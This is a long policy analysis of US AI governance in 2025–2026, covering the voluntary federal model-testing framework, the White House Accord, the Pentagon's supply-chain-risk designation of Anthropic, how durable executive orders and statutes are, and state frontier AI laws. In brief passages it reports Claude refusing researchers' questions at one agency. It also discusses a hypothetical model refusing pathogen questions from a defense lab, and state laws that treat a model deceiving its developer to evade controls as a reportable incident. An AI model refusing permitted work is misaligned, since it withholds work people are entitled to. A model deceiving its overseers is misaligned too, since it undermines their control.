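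Trump gave his agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the program. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on August 4 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large AI companies at the White House and settled on a voluntary framework. The administration did not publish it. Smaller developers understandably complained, because they had not seen arrangements that they might one day need to follow and that their largest competitors had discussed with the government.

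On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public", though their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), was friendly toward the program itself. Withholding the test questions is defensible, since a published test of hacking or pathogen knowledge could help people train a model to pass it, or show them what to look for. It is hard to see why the government would also need to hide how long it keeps a model, who may use it, or whether it tests for biological risks at all.

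### The White House Accord

The White House published its next agreement in full. On September 29, Trump signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. All six companies made the same four promises, and on December 3 they agreed on dates with the administration. The dates come from White House statements in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

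| What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Have an internal team check that these controls work | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
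| Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this | "Aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Unlike the June order, the Accord mentions biosecurity, but it doesn't say which biological abilities are dangerous or require companies to test models before release and hold back any that fail. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. The December statement also mentions biosecurity, but the stated aim of those controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, not to keep them from helping a person grow a virus.

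A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the Accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a positive step in many ways, but said it left questions open. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

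Existing law might still give the Accord some force. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat this as deception. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can also shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court hearing a negligence suit after an attack might therefore ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. Such a suit would come too late for the victims, but the prospect of one could make developers more careful.

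The White House followed up on the Accord but did not give it legal force. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that in October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on keeping the American lead. Trump had also asked his science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November.

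### What happened when Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, before they fell out. Anthropic says it had agreed to drop every usage restriction except the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

After threatening to use the Defense Production Act, the administration punished Anthropic in a different way. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted on March 2, in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, that both orders came in social media posts that cited no legal authority.

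The Pentagon supplied the authority later that week, under two procurement statutes. Both let it exclude a risky supplier from contracts and from its contractors' work. The difference between them decided the two lawsuits that followed:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 is about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will do something similar.

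Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation before a federal judge in San Francisco, who blocked it temporarily in March and permanently in August. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements about AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling therefore rested on the First Amendment as well as the statute.

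In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the challenge, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. On September 25, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

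The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The statute mentions people who "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took this to include controlling how it works, so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson thought the statute required malicious intent, as Section 3252 does. The Pentagon no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and might send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority also resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

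The Pentagon had skipped the procedures that the statute requires before excluding a supplier. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority excused this as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Henderson's reading of the statute is arguable either way, but this part of the majority's reasoning is troubling, because an official who has already decided could always say that a hearing would have made no difference.

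Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. One designation has no effect unless an appeal restores it, and the other is in force. The one in force is enough to hurt the company, because Pentagon contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

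### How free developers are to refuse

The government can choose its suppliers, so stopping purchases of Claude would have been unremarkable. But the designation also affected what other companies could use in their Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

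A developer might train its model to refuse detailed questions about pathogens, and a military laboratory that works on defenses against them might want answers. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could argue that the refusals make the model unreliable and the developer a supply-chain risk. It would be more sensible to ask for a special version, but the ruling doesn't require that. The statute would be less useful against a developer with too few safeguards, because it protects the government's own systems and not the public. The Pentagon could refuse to buy such a model, but that wouldn't make it safer for everyone else.

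The evidence that developers join safety programs out of fear is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days after losing in the appeals court and three months after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. That timing could suggest duress, but Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development earlier that month, so he would quite possibly have signed anyway. The government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model, and there is no public case of it punishing a developer for declining a safety test.

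Still, a developer can see the risk of declining without a direct threat, because the government inviting it to share a model also buys AI, controls exports and helps choose which partners get early access to new models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) says participation may become an industry norm even if companies aren't punished for declining. The June program is legally voluntary because no law requires anyone to join, but a company that wants federal contracts and foreign customers is probably under some pressure to participate.

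### The case for agreements, and against

Voluntary agreements are fast. The June framework took about two months from order to agreement, about as long as a regulation's comment and waiting periods alone. Voluntary agreements also give the government access to people who understand the models. Engineers who have chosen to cooperate may explain a model's odd behavior to government testers more freely than engineers at a company worried about admitting a violation. There is also little to litigate, because a court doesn't have to find clear authorization from Congress for a test the developer agreed to.

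These are good reasons to use agreements while Congress debates bills on mandatory testing, but weaker reasons to rely on agreements alone, because a developer can withdraw. It is most likely to want to withdraw when a test has gone badly and a competitor is about to release something better. If the terms and results are secret, the public may not learn that it has withdrawn.

The pressure to cooperate, like the export powers, is weakest on developers that publish their weights, especially those without federal contracts, and on privately funded laboratories that build design tools. Through voluntary agreements, the government can probably learn a good deal about the best-known models, whose developers mostly test for biological risks already. The agreements give it little influence over a developer that would rather not know about its models' risks. The government can also leave an agreement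 as easily as a company can.

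## How executive orders end, and what outlives them

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. A president can cancel any earlier president's order by signing a new one, without giving a reason, asking for comments or waiting. But agencies had spent more than a year carrying out Biden's instructions, and revoking the order did not undo their work.

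### What became of Biden's AI order

Much of that work was already complete, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order that told his advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order, and told agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies could do this only as far as the law allowed, so they would have had to follow the proper procedure to repeal any final regulation they had issued.

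| What the order led to | Status in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers | In force, without a final regulation | Ended |
| Reports from cloud companies on foreign customers | Proposed regulation | Stalled by Trump's freeze on new rules |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | In force | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| Computing power for academic researchers | Pilot program | Outlived the order |
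| Guide to the risks of generative AI | Published | Outlived the order |

The reporting duty depended on officials who wanted the reports, and it ended because the new administration did not want them. Trump had withdrawn an instruction, but the Commerce Department still had its power under section 705 of the Defense Production Act and could have kept demanding the same information.

Trump gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its guidance on agencies' own use of AI. He could hardly have scrapped the guidance altogether, because a 2020 statute requires OMB to guide agencies on AI and to keep the guidance up to date. OMB replaced Biden's main memo but kept much of its content. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories of their AI uses, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes.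 OMB merged Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category. It could make these changes quickly because the memo instructs agencies, not the public.

The AI Safety Institute did not end with the order, because the Commerce Department had created it under its own long-standing powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* points out. People often count it among the order's products because the department announced it a day later. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had asked Congress to give the institute a basis in statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead that campaign, so it isn't a neutral source on the institute's popularity, but the list of supporters is still striking.

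In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and would be industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's promise that it would focus on "demonstrable risks", with biosecurity among his examples. So biological testing survived the change of president. But because no statute had created the institute, Lutnick could change its name and purpose with a press statement, and a later secretary could do the same.

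The guide to generative AI risks lasted because companies already had copies and nobody had to do anything to keep it available. The Commerce Department also kept whatever it had learned from developers' reports after the duty to send them ended.

*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential policymaking, offers another explanation for why some policies last. A president's action can strengthen the groups that benefit from it, which weakens the opposition a successor could draw on. The AI Safety Institute gave developers contact with government scientists, which they wanted. The reporting duty created paperwork for developers, and its main beneficiaries were members of the public whom an early warning might one day protect, most of whom did not know it existed.

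Nothing in the table that outlived the order put a legal duty on a private company, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to bind frontier developers by executive order. In May 2025 Trump also told officials to revise or replace the framework for synthesis screening, which had pressured DNA suppliers only through conditions on grants.

### How long orders usually last

Most executive orders last much longer than Biden's did. *Between Two Fires*, a political science manuscript, tracked 2,951 nonceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them (32.9 percent) and substantively amended another 330 (11.2 percent). The chance that a president would revoke a particular order in any given year averaged 1.1 percent.

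These numbers do not rule out Steidler's prediction in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*. As officials prepared to meet AI companies about the voluntary testing framework in August 2026, Steidler predicted that later orders would revoke it unless Congress passed a law. The average includes many orders that no later president cares about, and an order that has lost all practical effect can stay on the books for decades. Presidents also revoke orders for reasons other than disagreement. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

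An executive order's lifespan depends on its own characteristics and on the political climate it later faces, according to *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017), which analyzed all orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Orders that presidents issue while in conflict with Congress tend to last longer. *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, also by Thrower, attributes this to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

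*Between Two Fires* concentrates on the president who inherits the order. Presidents mostly revoke orders that are far from their own views, and they do it when Congress and the public are unlikely to punish them:

- The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the president's opponents controlled Congress than when his own party did.
- The odds fell by 83 percent when the president's disapproval rating rose from 28 to 46 percent.
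- They were 56 percent lower in a presidential election year.

Divided government had no significant effect on amendments, so a president who faces a hostile Congress may narrow an order by amending it when he would otherwise have revoked it.

Biden's order fits this pattern only in part. Trump disagreed sharply with it, and his party controlled both houses of Congress. But Biden had signed it while Republicans held the House, which should have helped it last longer. Gallup also put Trump's disapproval rating at 48 percent in January 2025, high enough to make revocation less likely by the manuscript's estimates. One order can't refute a statistical pattern. More importantly, the data stop in 2013, and presidents seem to revoke orders more quickly now. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders during his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. Trump rescinded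 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on January 20, 2025, alone. For an AI order on which the parties disagree, that day is probably a better guide to the risk of revocation than the average since 1955.

Even then, Trump left in place two AI-related orders that Biden had signed in his last weeks, according to a law firm's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*. He revoked the one on data centers in July 2025 but only amended the one on cybersecurity. Steidler could therefore be wrong about the voluntary testing program. The program places few demands on developers, and a successor who wanted stricter testing might find it easier to amend the June 2026 order than to start again.

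A president can't always reverse the effects of a predecessor's order. In 2015 Obama recalled some kinds of military equipment from police departments, including tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order two years later, but by then the military had scrapped much of the equipment, and the Michigan National Guard had blown up old vehicles in target practice. With AI, the irreversible step is more likely to be the release of a model. If a testing duty lapses for six months and a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights in that time, restoring the duty will not get the weights back. A gap between two presidents' orders could therefore do permanent damage even if the second order is as strict as the first.

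### Undoing a regulation

*Public Health Policies Have a Shelf Life* (2026), from the Arizona Public Health Association (AzPHA), suggests judging how long a federal policy will last by whether it is a law, a regulation or an executive order. This is a sensible rule of thumb. A regulation is harder to undo than an order because the agency has to repeat the rulemaking process and defend its reasons in court.

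The leading case on rescinding agency rules is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with some 1982 models. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981. It reasoned that the rule might not save many lives, because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars and drivers could detach most of those belts. The Supreme Court held that the rescission was arbitrary, because an agency must give a reasoned explanation for dropping a rule, just as it must for adopting one, and the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

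Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency can still change its policy without proving that the new one is better than the old one. It must give good reasons, and a more detailed explanation if its new view of the facts contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. If the Commerce Department had found after careful testing that models gave novices real help with pathogens, a later administration could not repeal a safety rule just by asserting that they don't.

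*DHS v. Regents* (2020) shows that even an informal agency policy can be hard to end. In 2012 the Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memo, without notice and comment, that protected from deportation some immigrants who had come to the country as children and let them apply for permission to work. The Trump administration tried to end the program in 2017, when it covered about 700,000 people, but the program outlasted Trump's first term. The Supreme Court agreed that the department could end it but ruled, five to four, that it had not done so properly. Officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or weighed how much people had come to rely on the program.

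An agency policy can have some protection that a president's order lacks, because a president can revoke an order without satisfying the Administrative Procedure Act. That protection would help an AI safety rule less than it helped the immigrants. Most developers would be glad to lose a testing duty, so a court would find that they had relied little on the rule. Someone else would have to sue to save it and show that its repeal injured them. State Farm, as an insurer, had an obvious interest in safer cars. For a rule about pathogens, the best plaintiff might be a company that sells model testing, since a member of the public would have trouble proving that repeal had made an attack on them more likely.

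The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quicker way to remove a recent regulation. Congress can cancel the rule with a joint resolution that the president signs. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough. The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute authorizes it. Congress used the procedure in 2001 against a Labor Department rule on ergonomic injuries such as repetitive strain, and the department has not issued a similar rule since.

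Congress has a limited number of working days to cancel a new rule, but the period starts again for rules that an outgoing administration finishes late in its term. In early 2025, Congress could therefore cancel regulations that agencies had finished since roughly August 2024. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for AI developers in September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed his order. If the department had rushed out a final version before he left office, supporters of the reports might have been worse off than with no regulation, because the new Republican Congress could have cancelled the regulation and kept a future administration from writing a similar one.

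An administration can also stop enforcing a regulation long before repealing it, and courts seldom review that decision. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. A final regulation is most useful when a new administration is indifferent to it. If the new president is determined to get rid of it, the rule may remain legally binding for another year or two but constrain companies much less in practice.

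### Statutes that expire or go unused

To repeal a statute, both houses of Congress have to pass a bill, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. Passing a bill is so hard that most permanent statutes stay in place by default. But a statute with a sunset clause expires unless Congress passes a bill to extend it, and the Defense Production Act lapsed this way for six weeks in 2025.

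A program for chemical plants is a closer parallel to AI biosecurity. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk plants to guard against terrorists who might steal or release dangerous chemicals, and the program eventually covered about 3,200 sites. Its statutory authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to passing the bill without a full vote, and the authority lapsed. The regulations still existed, but the department could no longer enforce them.

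Congress can also leave a statute in place but withhold the money to carry it out. Federal law lets people with serious criminal convictions apply to regain the right to own a gun, but from 1992 Congress used its annual spending bills to bar the federal firearms bureau from acting on individuals' applications, so the bureau did not process them for decades. A law that required CAISI to test every frontier model could fail without Congress intending it, if CAISI had too few scientists. Steidler reports that CAISI's budget was $20 million a year in July 2026, when the president's science adviser agreed that it should be $100 million. A statute can authorize the larger sum, but CAISI gets the money only if Congress also appropriates it.

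A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later, the same day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times. A president who disliked a statute on AI testing could try the same thing, and it would be hard to find anyone with standing to sue.

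Yet the TikTok law still influenced companies. Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores until mid-February, by which time the Attorney General had given them written assurances. The law allowed penalties of up to $5,000 for each user, and a later administration could have sued over violations committed during the delay. Companies have no comparable reason to worry about an executive order after a president revokes it. An AI developer that skipped a test required by statute would have to consider whether the president in four years' time might enforce the law, and its lawyers and insurers would probably consider that too.

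Statutes are more durable than executive orders, but how much more depends on how Congress writes and funds them. A permanent duty that carries its own penalties and that states can also enforce should outlast a hostile administration fairly well. A duty that expires every few years and depends on one federal office might not be much more durable than a regulation.

### When durability is a problem

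A statute's durability is an advantage only if the rule is worth keeping. In 1986 Congress let investigators obtain without a warrant emails that a provider had stored for more than 180 days, when few people left their mail on a provider's computers that long. By 2016 people routinely kept their correspondence there, and the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill. A statute on AI could become outdated faster, because AI changes every few months, and Congress might be just as slow to update it.

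The obvious risk is a fixed threshold for the computing power used in training, which Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act both used to identify the models that needed closer oversight. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this works well only while bigger training runs are the main source of new abilities. Developers have also improved models by letting them do more computation when answering, which may not count toward a training threshold. A law that relied on the threshold could miss a dangerous model and burden a harmless one that happened to be large.

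The problem is probably worse for biosecurity. Even the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models was a guess about how much computing power a dangerous design tool would need. If researchers found a more efficient method, they could build an equally capable tool with less computing power than the threshold.

Congress can put the duty in the statute and let an agency update the technical details. Similarly, the Commerce Department was supposed to replace the thresholds in Biden's order, and the European Commission must update the threshold in the European Union's act as the technology changes. In 2002, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to keep a list of dangerous pathogens and review it at least every two years. This kind of updating is fairly safe legally even after *Loper Bright*, because Congress has expressly left the choice to the agency.

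This is a good answer to outdated numbers, but Caputo points out that a law's wording can become outdated too. The European act covers "models", which seemed natural when legislators wrote it, but some of the risk now comes from systems and agents built around a model. An agency allowed to change only the computing threshold can't fix that. Congress could let the agency define coverage by what an AI system can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a listed pathogen. But the agency would then need reliable tests, and developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

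Letting an agency update the rule also removes some of the durability that made a statute attractive. An administration that disliked the testing duty could raise the threshold until it covered no one, without asking Congress to repeal anything. It would have to justify the change under *State Farm*, and a court might find the justification inadequate, but that could take years. Congress could limit this risk by letting the agency add models to the law's coverage freely while requiring published evidence before it removes any. Some models that turned out to be safe would then be tested unnecessarily, which seems acceptable if the tests are cheap and the danger is an epidemic.

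Another suggestion is a sunset clause, which makes Congress reconsider the whole law after a few years. The risk is that Congress can let a law expire even when nearly all its members support it, as happened with the chemical program. A scheduled public review would also prompt Congress to reconsider the law, but the duty would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

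## State AI laws and the attempt to displace them by executive order

California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted laws that impose binding safety duties on frontier AI developers. California's duties have applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's begin on January 1, 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to fight state AI laws, but so far the order hasn't displaced any of these three.

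### What the state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. Later rounds of training count toward the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

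The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and decides whether to release a model, and then follow that framework
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model
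- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally

All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own rules and obey them, but doesn't specify which tests to run or when to hold a model back. This requirement closes one gap in the federal law against deception, under which a company can avoid liability by promising nothing. But a developer can still write weak rules, or weaken good ones if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims, partly to gather evidence for later laws.

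New York's RAISE Act was originally rather different from California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble that law. The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The remaining differences are mostly administrative.

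| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

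New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the developer has to identify itself but doesn't need the state to approve its model.

The penalties are small for large AI developers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Members of the public can't sue under the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so enforcement depends on state officials.

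Illinois chose a similar approach in SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the bill with the other two laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California has since added rules for AI auditors. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and nine days later ordered officials to carry them out faster. Auditors will have to register with the state, but developers don't have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom's order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies. More states may follow in 2027, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, as Lau and colleagues report.

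### How the laws treat biological harm

The California and New York statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the listed kinds of conduct by the model, the first of which is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

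A large developer therefore has to explain publicly how it decides whether a model could guide someone through growing a pathogen, and what it does if the model could. The duty still applies if the developer publishes the model's weights, because both statutes define deployment to include making a model available for copying. Export controls mostly don't apply to developers that publish their weights.

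The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, so a developer could argue that its model only repeats published papers. That argument is much weaker when a model diagnoses why a particular experiment failed, since nobody has published that diagnosis.

The incident reports will probably give little early warning of a biological attack, because most of the listed incidents require someone to have already been harmed. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a developer discovers during testing that its model gives expert help with a virus, that isn't a reportable incident, although the developer may have to summarize the result when it releases the model.

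Neither law covers most biological design tools, which aren't general-purpose models and usually fall well below the computing threshold.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt these laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A leaked draft had criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative, but the signed order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock concluded that SB 53 had gone from a virtually certain target to a probable one.

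Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state law gives way if it conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty. A federal regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive order declaring that states should not regulate AI expresses only the president's policy preference, so it gives courts no federal law to apply in place of a state's.

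Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject, even without a conflict between state and federal law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, which Congress deregulated while barring states from regulating prices, routes and services. Congress has refused to do anything similar for AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

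Trump's order directs federal officials to look for ways to remove or discourage state AI laws, and directs his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, but it doesn't claim to preempt any state law itself. Baker Botts (2026) advises companies to keep complying with the state laws already in effect until a court intervenes.

### Suing the states

A January 9 memo from the Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), set up the group that Trump had asked for. The Commerce Department is supposed to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force. A referral has no legal effect on its own. The Justice Department still has to sue and persuade a judge to grant an injunction, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

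The task force could argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law. That argument is hard to make against frontier safety laws, because there are hardly any federal regulations for them to conflict with. The administration removed one possible source of conflict when it ended Biden's reporting requirement without replacing it.

The other main argument is the dormant Commerce Clause, the long-standing court doctrine that Congress's power over interstate commerce limits what states may do even when Congress hasn't acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Bullock reads *Ross* to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 53 doesn't do that, and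 many of the companies it regulates are Californian.

Critics of the state laws prefer to rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replies that whether they do is a policy judgment for legislators. The law in *Pike* was also meant to help the state's cantaloupe growers, and the Court noted that it was not a safety law.

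The administration could argue that AI models differ from pork because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. The strictest state might then set the rule for everyone. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, objects that by not acting, Congress subjects 300 million Americans to laws enacted without their consent. That objection would be serious if a state banned the release of a model, but it is much less persuasive against a requirement to publish a safety framework, since Bullock notes that every frontier developer already publishes one.

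### Withholding federal money

Trump also told the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. The order targets the estimated $21 billion that states don't need for building networks, out of a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021. Other agencies must check whether they can withhold discretionary grants too.

To succeed in court, the administration would have to show that Congress allowed these conditions. The broadband statute distributes money to states by formula and doesn't mention AI. According to the order, fragmented AI rules could undermine broadband projects, but Bullock finds that claim hard to take seriously. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

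Withholding broadband money may be the administration's most effective way to put pressure on states. The broadband statute exempts funding decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act and lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around that by arguing that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers, but the dispute could hold up the money for years. California and New York can probably afford to wait. A poorer state with many rural residents might drop its AI bill, even if it would eventually have won in court.

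### The FCC and the FTC

The order calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid regulation could preempt those laws, and it might replace much of SB 53. But the commission would need authority from Congress, and the Communications Act gives it power over telecommunications, which does not include AI. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but thinks the commission is "highly unlikely" to succeed. The major questions doctrine would also make the attempt harder.

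The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the proposal, the commission argues that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

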